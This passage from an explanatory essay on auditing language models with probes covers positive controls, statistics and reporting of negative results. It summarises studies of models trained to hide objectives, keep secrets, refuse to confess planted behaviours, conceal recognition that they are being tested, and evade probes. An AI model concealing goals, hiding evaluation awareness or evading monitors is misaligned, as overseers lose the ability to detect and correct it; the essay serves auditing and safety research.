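For example, the organiser of a blind comparison might send a laboratory a vial labelled toluene that contains p-xylene. In one version the organiser tells the laboratory about the switch, and in the other only the sponsor. The passage then says that the laboratory expects the liquid to boil at 111 °C (toluene's boiling point) or 138 °C (p-xylene's). The auditor probes for whether this statement about the laboratory's expectation is correct. As in the milk stories, a linear probe must beat 75%. A second probe, for the liquid's real boiling point, would show whether the model had followed the passage.

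If the developer filtered such passages out of the training data, the auditor could use them for testing, since their vocabulary and format should still be familiar to the model. The auditor would still need to compare the probe with a classifier given only the words.

### Answers that take several steps

Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, but a model can do more computation by writing out its reasoning. If the model needs several sentences of reasoning to work out what somebody believes, a probe at the end of the prompt reads the activations before the model has worked it out.

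*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used activations from before a model began its answer to predict whether it would succeed. With gpt-oss-20b set to reason at length, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and a nonlinear one 0.76, so some of the information the linear probe missed was present in nonlinear form. But when the probes predicted the model's success rate over repeated attempts, long reasoning reduced the nonlinear probe's performance more than the linear one's. The paper suggests that some of the signal may be less accessible before the answer begins.

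The auditor could record activations while the model reasons, but the model may already have written "the laboratory still thinks it is toluene", and a probe on later tokens could just be detecting that sentence.

### What the fixes cost

| Cause of the miss | Possible fix | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong layer, token or component | Search many sites | More computing and more chance findings |
| Averaging | Compare averages, maximums and learned weights | More false alarms, or training on long texts |
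| Nonlinear code | Add a small nonlinear probe | Needs a control task that leaves room to detect a difference |
| Heavy penalty | Try several strengths | Needs separate data for choosing between them |
| Too few or unbalanced examples | Calculate the sample size first | Hundreds or thousands of labelled cases |
| Mismatched labels | Try other ways of dividing the cases | Depends on guessing the right division |
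| Unfamiliar inputs | Write cases from the model's own subject | Needs experts and new checks for wording |
| Reasoning over several steps | Probe while the model reasons | The written text may reveal the answer |

Kramár and colleagues found that including long prompts made training 22 times as expensive. Sparse autoencoders might help researchers find better labels, but they also miss many concepts.

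Trying more fixes on the same data can also create new false negatives, because correcting for more tests makes each one harder to pass. Trying 32 layers, three token positions, five penalties and two types of probe gives 960 combinations, and a simple correction divides the 5% significance level by 960. Detecting an accuracy of 55% with 80% power then takes about 2,200 test cases instead of 620. With 100 cases, a probe must get 70 right to pass, and one with a true accuracy of 60% will do so only about 2% of the time.

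An auditor can avoid correcting for multiple comparisons by choosing the best combination on one set of cases and testing only that combination on another, but the first set must be large enough to identify the best one. If it has only 100 cases, a useless probe will usually score higher by chance than a probe with a true accuracy of 60%.

Neighbouring layers contain similar information, so their results aren't independent and the simple correction is stricter than necessary. Repeating the entire search with shuffled labels gives a more accurate threshold. The auditor has to run the search hundreds of times to estimate that threshold well, but doesn't need any new labels.

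## How can planted knowledge show what a probe is able to detect?

An auditor can train a known piece of information into copies of a network and count how often the probe finds it. That rate estimates the probe's sensitivity, the probability that it reports the knowledge when the knowledge is present. Without this estimate, a low score on the chemistry model is hard to interpret.

Chemists check their assays in the same way. Suppose an analyst finds no lead in a sample of river water. Mud or salts may have interfered, so the analyst adds a known amount of lead (a "spike") to a second portion of the water and repeats the assay. If the assay misses the added lead, the first result can't be trusted. The spike has to go into the same river water, because an assay that works in pure water may fail in muddy water. The analyst also tries smaller spikes, to find the least lead the assay can detect,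 and tests a blank with no lead, to check for false alarms.

### From a spiked sample to a planted copy

The equivalent procedure for a probe is:

1. Choose a fact or social concept to plant, as close as possible to what the audit is looking for.
2. Train it into copies of the network at several doses, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000 documents. Train the clean copies for just as long, on similar documents that leave the knowledge out.
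3. Test each copy's behaviour to confirm that it learned the planted knowledge.
4. Give all the copies, unlabelled, to someone who runs the probe exactly as in the audit, with the same examples, search over layers and threshold.
5. Report the detection rate at each dose and the share of clean copies that produced a false alarm.

Some invented figures show why the third step matters. Suppose the auditor trains 30 copies at each dose:

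| Documents | Copies that learned the fact | Detections among those copies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 29 |

At the lowest dose, most of the probe's negative results are correct, because 24 copies learned nothing. At the middle dose, the probe fails to detect the knowledge in half of the copies that demonstrably have it.

The behaviour test excludes copies that have the knowledge but never use it, and those are the copies an auditor would most like to know about. A partial solution is to confirm that a copy uses the knowledge and then train the copy to hide it.

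Choosing what to plant is also difficult. The clean copies can't already know an invented fact, but a false-belief probe is meant to detect the ability to track beliefs, not knowledge of a fact. To test that probe, the auditor would have to plant this ability, perhaps by training copies on passages about blind trials and testing them on new ones. The audit is meant to find out whether the network already has this ability, so the clean copies might have some of it. An apparent false alarm on one of them could be a correct detection, so the auditor would need other networks, such as untrained copies, to measure false alarms.

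### Models trained to keep a secret

No published study seems to have carried out this whole procedure for a belief probe, but several have done parts of it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of knowledge while refusing to reveal it:

| Secret | Training data |
|---|---|
| A word, such as "gold" | 300 conversations in which the model gives hints but never says the word |
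| The user's gender | 500 questions with answers that suit a woman (or, in another model, a man) |
| An encoded instruction in the prompt | 43,000 examples of following such instructions |

They then checked that each model had learned its secret. The gender model, for example, had to answer two-choice questions that didn't reveal the user's gender but whose right answer depended on it. All the models did about as well as an original model that had the secret in its prompt.

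A smaller language model then tried to guess each secret. The best technique was to start the secret-keeping model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let it continue, which succeeded more than 90% of the time for gender and for the encoded instruction. Reading the activations with the logit lens or a sparse autoencoder also helped, but less. When Cywiński and colleagues applied the same tools to the original models as a control, the results didn't help the guesser, except with the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode.

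They attribute the weaker results from activations to the prompts. A model can refuse to reveal a secret without using it, so its activations may not contain the secret at that moment. An auditor would do better to ask for advice that depends on the user's gender than to ask what the user's gender is.

Cywiński and colleagues didn't fit probes to labelled activations. They couldn't have done so within a single gender model, because the secret is the same in every conversation, so a probe would have no classes to separate. But an experimenter could fit a gender probe like the dashboard study's on ordinary conversations, then check whether it outputs "female" for the planted model when the conversation contains no gender cue.

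### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then used the model to test auditors. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues extended the idea to 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in four ways. They trained each model on either example conversations or 40,000 documents describing the behaviour, then used one of two methods to train it not to confess.

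An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With an ordinary chat interface, one of the guesses was right 35.5% of the time. A tool that had the model continue many different raw texts raised this rate to 58.0%, while steering the model towards honesty lowered it to 22.3%.

The benefit of reading or changing a model's activations depended on how the model had learned the behaviour. Among models with the weaker training against confession, five tools that did this raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the model had learned from documents, but left it at about 34% when the model had learned from example conversations. Researchers who had tested only the models trained on documents would have concluded that these tools help in general.

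These are success rates for an agent using a tool, not estimates of the tool's own sensitivity. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence that the agent then ignored or misread. A probe with a threshold fixed in advance avoids this problem.

### Ten probes and a planted marker

The closest test of probes themselves comes from *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), which studies whether a model recognises that a prompt is a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to stop discussing evaluations in its reasoning but to keep adding the symbol, which thus provides a label for each prompt.

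The model responded to the idea of being evaluated, not only to the format of the prompt. On a set of harmful requests, telling the model it was being evaluated raised the rate of § from 5.0% to 94.3%, and telling it that it wasn't lowered the rate to zero.

Donnelly and colleagues fitted ten linear probes on the original Qwen model, which had never learned about the symbol, and applied them to the trained one. The table shows the AUROC just before the model began to reason, for the best probe and for a direction calculated from contrasting prompts about evaluation and deployment:

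| Prompts | Best probe | Contrast direction |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.794 | 0.477 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.931 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.494 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.443 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.485 |

The high scores on BBH are misleading because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the best probe's median was 0.527, close to chance. The Jacobian lens did a little better than the probes, with a median of 0.717 for the best of 22 ways of reading it.

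These failures show that a probe fitted on one model can work badly after that model is trained further. The information may still be present in the further-trained model's activations, and a new probe fitted on them might find it.

The labels may also be part of the problem. The model tends to add the symbol to prompts that the original model described as test questions, but not to those it flagged as possible attempts by the user to test its safety. In one set of tool-use tasks, the model added the symbol only 0.4% of the time even when the prompt announced an evaluation. The model may therefore recognise a test without adding the symbol, and a probe that correctly detected this would be marked wrong.

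Adding the contrast direction to the activations raised the rate of § on the harmful requests from 5.0% to 40.8%, but the same direction barely detected § outside BBH. A planted control for steering therefore can't replace a planted control for probing.

### How deeply does a planted belief go?

A copy might repeat a planted fact without treating it as true, so it takes more than one question to confirm from its behaviour that it believes the fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, by training on 40,000 invented documents about each fact and 40,000 ordinary web pages. One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

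The researchers tested whether the model would apply the planted fact without a reminder by asking it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told it that its training had included something false, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Most planted beliefs survived, but the most absurd ones were fragile. A model that had learned an inverse cube law of gravity used it in physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

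Slocum and colleagues then trained truth probes on general knowledge and tested them on the planted claims. Except in the most absurd cases, the probes mostly classified the planted claim as true and the real fact as false. They did the same when the false claim was only in the prompt, even though the model gave up those beliefs when argued with. So the probes detected that the model was treating a claim as true, but not how firmly it did so.

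Putting a fact in the prompt would be an easy control, and *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) strengthens this method by training the model on documents that match the facts in its prompt. One network could then serve as both the planted copy and the clean one, depending on whether the fact is in its prompt. However, the model still gave up the belief under argument more easily than a belief instilled by training on 10,000 documents. A probe might also just detect the fact in the prompt rather than the model's belief in it.

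### Checking the instrument and its control

A planted copy is a positive control, a case in which the right answer is "yes". Positive controls can themselves fail, as *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) illustrates with a test of sparse-autoencoder features. The test removes a feature associated with a word and checks whether this harms the model's prediction of that word more than its other predictions. For the control, the researchers removed a direction chosen because it should strongly affect the word's score:

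| Model and layer | Controls detected | Controls with the wrong effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

The 0.07 doesn't mean that the test misses 93% of real effects, because in 93% of those cases removing the direction harmed the prediction of the word less than other predictions, so there was no effect of the intended kind to detect. These cases are like a planted copy that never learned its fact. In the smaller model, where the controls worked, the test detected 90% of them overall but supported only 40% of the features under study. Poor sensitivity is therefore unlikely to explain most of the unsupported features, unless real features have subtler effects than directions chosen for their strength.

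The difference between 0.79 and 1.00 also matters, because it occurred within one model. Sensitivity measured at one layer doesn't automatically apply to another.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes an instrument that would have returned "absent" whether or not a direction was related to morality. It measured how much of a direction lies within a three-dimensional space of directions related to morality, at the last token before OLMo-3-7B-Instruct replies. Known moral directions, each left out of the space in turn, scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the cut-off of 0.557 that 95% of random directions also fell below. A low score was therefore no evidence that a direction was unrelated to morality.

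The activations at this token vary along very few dimensions. One can count these as

effective dimensions = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance along one principal component. The count was 14.7 at this token but over 40 in the text of the request. A random direction's typical overlap with a three-dimensional space is about √(3/14.7), or 0.45, so chance alone produces scores as high as those of the moral directions. With 4,096 equally used dimensions it would be about 0.03.

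An auditor should run the positive control at the same token and layer as the audit. The problem may not affect fitted probes in the same way, since Kwon's worked well just before the reply. Reblitz-Richardson's evidence also comes from a single research programme, which established each kind of failure in only one or two models.

### Why the clean copies need training too

Training changes a network even when it teaches nothing relevant. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured this in Qwen3-1.7B by recording which sparse-autoencoder features tend to be active together. They compared the 10,000 strongest links between features on a scale from 0 (the same links) to 1 (none in common). A short round of fine-tuning moved the model 0.057 to 0.061 from the original, and runs that differed only in random seed ended 0.034 to 0.038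 apart. An auditor who compared copies containing planted knowledge with the untouched original could mistake such differences for a sign of that knowledge.

A few repeats don't provide much certainty, however large the difference. Suppose k training runs all differ more from the original than from each other. If training had no systematic effect, the original would be like one more run, and the chance that it was the odd one out would be as high as 1/(k + 1). With four runs, the p-value therefore can't be below 0.20, and reaching 0.05 takes 19 runs.

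The study also contains an accidental planted control. A light round of reinforcement learning improved the model's accuracy on its task, so it had learned something. Yet the trained model was no farther from the original than repeated runs were from each other. The researchers rightly treat this as a failure to detect a change, not as evidence that nothing changed.

More training doesn't necessarily make a change easier to detect. With a method that trains on preferred and rejected answers, the model's distance from the original was about the same after 12, 29 and 60 steps. The auditor therefore has to measure how detection varies with the amount of training instead of assuming that it rises smoothly.

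### What 30 detections out of 30 establish

Suppose the probe finds the knowledge in all 30 planted copies. If its sensitivity is s, the probability of 30 detections in a row is s³⁰. The 95% confidence limit is the sensitivity at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

s³⁰ = 0.05, so s = 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.905

The probe could still be missing up to 9.5% of cases. When a probe detects all n cases tested, this upper limit is roughly 3/n, which gives 10% here.

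| Copies, all detected | Miss rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single miss among 30 copies raises the limit on the miss rate to about 15%. By the same calculation, if the probe flags none of 30 clean copies, the limit on its false-alarm rate is still 9.5%. Each dose needs its own copies, so an experiment with four doses and a clean group would take 150 training runs to reach this precision in every group.

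The copies also have to be independent. If all 30 contain the same fact and differ only in their random seed, the experiment mostly shows that the probe can find that one fact. The 56 models in AuditBench contain only 14 behaviours, with four versions of each. If a method always succeeds or fails on all four versions together, finding all 56 counts as only 14 independent results, and the miss rate could be as high as 19% rather than 5%. An auditor should therefore plant many different facts instead of training many copies on a few. The probe has to be tuned on a separate set of planted copies, or the measured detection rate will be too high.

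### Is planted knowledge too easy to find?

The main objection to this method is that a network may store knowledge from fine-tuning more strongly or more simply than knowledge from pretraining. A probe could then find every planted fact and still miss what the network picked up from millions of ordinary documents.

Good evidence supports this concern. In an earlier version of their experiment, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word model only on the secret task, and reading its activations worked unrealistically well. They now mix in ten unrelated examples for each one about the secret. Chen and colleagues describe a related finding by Minder and colleagues that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in the activations even on the first few tokens of random text. These traces revealed the subject of the training, though mixing in pretraining data largely removed them.

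Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model represents planted facts like ordinary knowledge. They planted 20 true and 20 false facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that they hadn't planted. They fitted each probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 facts, then tested it on the one left out. The probes identified most of the planted falsehoods as false, so the model apparently didn't represent them quite like things it had learned to be true. The falsehoods they missed were plausible claims about recent events, including all of those dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated before. The probes may partly have been detecting the style of the invented documents used to plant the facts, which contain more words of surprise than ordinary web text.

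The objection weakens a success more than a failure. If a probe misses knowledge that is unusually easy to find, the auditor has good reason to distrust its silence about the chemistry model. If it finds such knowledge, it may still miss fainter traces. (The bias could also run the other way, since a concept that a network used throughout pretraining may be easier to read than one it met in a brief round of fine-tuning.)

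The easiest remedy is to use lower doses. The most relevant detection rate comes from the lowest dose at which a copy's behaviour shows that it has the knowledge. But a lower dose may only weaken the same simple encoding, whereas pretraining could produce a different one.

The auditor could plant the knowledge in varied forms, using documents for some copies of the model, example conversations for others, and for the rest, data from which the model has to infer a fact that no example states, such as the user's gender. Mixing in plenty of unrelated text and choosing knowledge that doesn't contradict what the model already knows should make the copies more realistic. The lowest detection rate among these forms is a safer guide than the average, because nobody knows which form a real leak would resemble.

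The most convincing control would plant the knowledge during pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models show that such experiments are feasible. The chemistry model's developer could train a series of smaller models on the same chemistry data, adding back none, a little or all of the text about people that the filter had removed. The knowledge would then enter the models as it would in a real leak. The developer would still have to assume that a probe's sensitivity in the small models applies to the large one. Bortoletto and colleagues found that belief probes were more accurate in larger models, which makes that assumption more plausible, but they studied models trained on ordinary text.

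## How much does a negative result count against the presence of knowledge?

The strength of a negative result as evidence depends on the probe's error rates. If a probe detects knowledge 95% of the time when it is present, finding nothing is strong evidence that the knowledge is absent. The strength of that evidence is unknown unless someone has measured how often the probe succeeds.

Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let π be the probability that the auditor gave to the knowledge being present before the test, s the probe's sensitivity, and f its false-alarm rate, the probability that it reports knowledge that isn't there. Then

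P(present | negative) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

The term π(1 − s) is the probability that the probe misses knowledge that is present, and (1 − π)(1 − f) is the probability of a correct negative. For example, if 100 of 200 networks have the knowledge and the probe's false-alarm rate is 5%, it correctly returns a negative for 95 of the 100 networks without the knowledge. If its sensitivity is 60%, it also misses 40 of the 100 networks that have the knowledge. So 40 of the 135 negatives are wrong, and the probability that the knowledge is present after a negative result is still about 30%. If the sensitivity is 95%, only 5 of 100 negatives are wrong, and that probability falls to 5%.

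| Sensitivity | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 60% | 4% | 30% | 79% |
| 80% | 2% | 17% | 65% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 5% | 32% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

In the top row, the probe reports the knowledge equally often whether or not it is there, so a negative result doesn't change the probability that it is present. The last column may apply to the chemistry model, since the filter could easily have missed some text about people. A negative result multiplies the odds of presence by (1 − s)/(1 − f) whatever the starting odds, so auditors who disagree about those odds can still agree on how much the result counts. That factor is 0.42 at a sensitivity of 60% and 0.05 at 95%.

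Without a measured sensitivity, the factor could be almost anything, so an auditor who starts with a 50% probability that the knowledge is present could end up anywhere from 50% down to zero. Treating every sensitivity from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives 34%, but this number comes from the auditor's assumption, not the experiment. Tests on planted copies provide data to replace the assumption, though even 30 detections out of 30 are compatible with a sensitivity of 90.5%, which would leave a probability of 9%.

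### Ten probes with the same blind spot

Running more probes helps only if they fail in different cases. Suppose ten probes each have a sensitivity of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and all ten find nothing. If their errors are independent, each negative result multiplies the odds that the knowledge is present by 0.42, so all ten together lower the probability from 50% to 0.02%.

But perhaps 30% of the networks that have the knowledge store it in a nonlinear form, and a linear probe gives a positive result on only 5% of these, the same rate as on networks without the knowledge. In the other 70%, each probe finds the knowledge about 84% of the time. Each probe's overall sensitivity is still 60% (0.7 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.05), so testing the probes one at a time wouldn't reveal that they fail on the same networks.

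| Negative results | Independent errors | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 15% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 23% |

Adding more linear probes, however many, would not bring the last figure below 23%. Planted copies can reveal the overlap, provided the auditor records which copies each probe misses, not just how many.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a general version of this point. Adding a monitor to a group makes it possible to distinguish more situations only if the new monitor separates some pair that none of the others separates. Two monitors that draw the same distinctions therefore count as one, except that averaging their readings may reduce noise, which the theory doesn't model. Ten linear probes fitted to the same stories at neighbouring layers are close to being a single monitor. A nonlinear probe, or a different way of labelling the stories,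 would probably add more than an eleventh linear probe.

Questioning the model provides another kind of evidence, but it too can miss knowledge the model has. Mahran also proves that a model which draws every distinction a weaker model draws can in principle imitate the weaker model exactly, so no behavioural test could then tell the two apart.

### What is supposed to be absent?

The calculation also needs a definite claim about what is or isn't present. A linear probe directly tests whether a property is linearly decodable at one site, such as the last token at layer 20. A negative result shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable at that site, as Braun notes in summarising earlier work on probing.

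Saying that the information isn't present in any form is a much bigger step, and taken literally it is nearly always false. A network's activations usually preserve most of the story it has read, and the story determines what Noor believes. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code. In Shannon's theory of information, the messages carry a lot of information about the enemy's plans because somebody with unlimited computing power could decode them, but they are nearly useless to anyone else.

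Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a set V of permitted readers:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

For a probe, Y is the label and X is the activation. H_V(Y) is the lowest average cross-entropy that any permitted reader can reach without X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with X.

Suppose an attention head stores separately whether Noor saw the swap (s) and whether the statement is up to date (m), with all four cases equally common. Without the activation, the best prediction of the protagonist's label has an expected loss of 1 bit. With the activation, a linear probe still has a loss of 1 bit because it can't combine s and m, while a small nonlinear probe has a loss of 0. The head therefore carries no usable information about Noor's belief for the linear probe and the full 1 bit for the nonlinear one. If any function can serve as a probe, then, as *Conditional probing*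 (2021) points out, two representations are equally useful whenever one can be converted into the other without losing information, however hard the conversion is. So an auditor should report which kinds of probe failed, rather than that the knowledge is "not present in any form".

Each probe tests one concept, but the strongest conclusion, that the model has no knowledge of minds at all, covers an open-ended list of them. Suppose an auditor tests 20 concepts and each negative result leaves a 5% probability that the concept is present. If the concepts are independent, the probability that the model has at least one of them is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The true figure is probably lower because the concepts are related. For example, a model that can't track beliefs is less likely to understand deception. But a model could learn that authors dislike contradiction without tracking anybody's beliefs,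 and any list will omit concepts that nobody thought of.

A developer may not need such a broad conclusion. For example, Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about audits depends mainly on whether the system models what its reviewers approve of, which is a narrow enough question to test.

### Evidence of absence and proof of absence

Yetman compares a simple probe to a child on a scavenger hunt. If the child can follow the clues, an adult surely can, but the child's failure is only weak evidence that an adult would fail. Likewise, one probe's failure is poor evidence that the information is missing. Yetman therefore recommends trying many different probes, and argues that if all of them fail, we have strong but defeasible evidence that the information is absent.

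The argument relies partly on probes taking shortcuts. A probe for false belief will use anything correlated with false belief, so if every probe fails, the activations apparently encode neither false belief nor its correlates. This makes a negative result more convincing when the test stories contain such shortcuts. But careful experimenters remove them, and then a failure doesn't show whether the network encodes them.

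The strength of the evidence also depends on which probes the researchers tried. For example, linear probes on the Othello network all did poorly until researchers relabelled the discs. The failure of every probe tried is strong evidence that the knowledge is absent if the probes have different blind spots and the whole set has a high measured sensitivity. In the example where the probes shared a blind spot, the probability that the network had the knowledge was 23% after they all failed.

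Mahran sets a stricter standard. On this account, a probe can certify that a network draws a distinction, but it can certify that the network doesn't draw one only if the probe loses nothing of the representation it reads. The proof is easy to follow with two situations and two possible networks, each with an activation of two numbers:

| Situation | Activation in network A | Activation in network B |
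|---|---|---|
| Noor saw the swap | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Noor missed the swap | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

A probe that reads only the first number outputs 1 in all four cases, whichever network it is used on, so it can't show that a network treats the two situations alike. A probe that reads the second number outputs 0 and then 1 on network B. A fixed rule can't give two outputs for the same activation, so network B's activations must differ between the two situations, which means it distinguishes them. To certify that network A doesn't, the auditor needs a readout that gives different outputs for any two different activations, such as one that reports both numbers.

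A linear probe is far from a complete readout of an activation. If the activation has 4,096 numbers, the probe measures the position along one direction and discards everything along the 4,095 directions perpendicular to it. Even a complete readout could rule out knowledge only at the site it reads.

The proof is sound, but it concerns certainty, so it doesn't contradict Yetman's claim about evidence. A negative result that lowers the probability that the knowledge is present from 50% to 5% is well worth having, even though it doesn't prove the knowledge is absent.

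A complete readout also wouldn't help much in practice. Noor's two stories contain different words, so the full activations will almost always differ somewhere, even in a network with random weights. That difference doesn't show that the network represents what Noor believes. Mahran similarly acknowledges that a system able to copy its input distinguishes all inputs, regardless of what it understands. The theory also treats distinctions as all or nothing, whereas real activations are noisy.

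### Could the knowledge be unreadable?

Haralambiev proves, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that what triggers a model's behaviour could depend on the input in such a complicated way that no efficient probe would predict it noticeably better than chance, even with more data. In this worst case, a probe's sensitivity would be about the same as its false-alarm rate, as in the top row of the first table, so a negative result would not count against the presence of knowledge.

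Ordinary training probably would not produce such an encoding, because it favours encodings that later layers can use. Most of a network's computation is linear (Elhage and colleagues, quoted by Yetman), so information that is convenient for later layers is often convenient for a linear probe too. A network that acts on scrambled information also has to unscramble it first, and a probe might be able to read it then. Haralambiev hypothesises that safety training might push models towards scrambled encodings.

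These reasons are weaker if training penalises readable encodings. Haralambiev cites work by Gupta and Jenner in which models trained to evade probes learned to do so. A developer should therefore keep the auditor's probes out of training. For a chemistry model that nobody has trained to evade probes, an ordinary nonlinear code is a more realistic worry than a cryptographic one.

### Reporting a negative result

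*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) is a useful example of how to report a negative result. It tests whether a language model that has chosen one path represents the paths it didn't choose. A preregistered probe, run once on a sealed test set, scored 0.020 on 293 pairs of cases. A baseline that used only the text and the model's choice scored 0.195, so at least some of the answers could be predicted from information the probe failed to use.

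In a later experiment, Sion kept the model's choice the same and varied which of two unchosen options led any further. The probe was right 52.1% of the time (p = 0.18), although the experiment passed its positive controls. Sion does not conclude that the model simulates the alternatives, or that it lacks any representation of them. The p-value implies a standard error of about two percentage points, so the true accuracy could easily be 55%. The result therefore counts against a strong signal where the probe was applied, but a weak one could still be there.

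Sion also had to correct the chance level. The original plan counted a pair of cases as a success only if the probe got both right, and set chance at 25%. But the right answers within a pair are always opposites, so a guesser who gives opposite answers gets both right half the time.

Braun's negative results show why a report should say where its sensitivity figure comes from. In simulations, Braun's method had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one to two percentage points in accuracy. Real text varied in ways the simulations did not, so that figure didn't apply to it. Braun found no contamination in any of the comparisons, but leaves open whether models represent familiarity with a text.

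A careful report should therefore state:

- the property tested, the kind of test cases and the controls for wording
- every site searched, including those the auditor tried and dropped
- the type of probe and how the auditor chose the final one
- the number of independent test cases, the chance level and the smallest effect the test could reliably detect
- the measured sensitivity and false-alarm rate, and the number of networks behind each
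- the claim that the result supports, and nearby claims that it doesn't

For the chemistry model, such a statement could read as follows (the figures are invented):

> In each test passage, someone switches a laboratory's sample, with or without telling the laboratory. The auditors tested whether the model's activations reveal what the laboratory expects of the sample. They fitted linear probes at the last token of 2,000 passages, after each of the model's 32 layers. They chose the best layer on another 1,000 passages and tested that probe once on 1,000 more, with phrasings that appeared in neither earlier set. The probe was right 52% of the time. A detection required a score significantly above 75%, the most that a linear probe can reach if the network hasn't combined what the laboratory knows with the content of the statement. A probe with a true accuracy of 78% would have passed about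 four times in five. A second probe, for the liquid's real boiling point, was right 97% of the time, so the model had followed the passages. The same procedure detected the ability to track such beliefs in 24 of 30 copies trained to have it and gave a false alarm on 2 of 40 untrained copies. Its sensitivity is therefore about 80%, but could be as low as 64%. The auditors found no layer at which a linear probe could read this kind of false belief from the last token. For someone who thought it 50% likely that the model could track such beliefs, the result lowers the probability to 17%, or to 27% if the sensitivity is as low as 64%. The auditors don't conclude that the model has no knowledge of minds, because they didn't search other tokens, look for nonlinear codes, or test for desires, intentions or deception.
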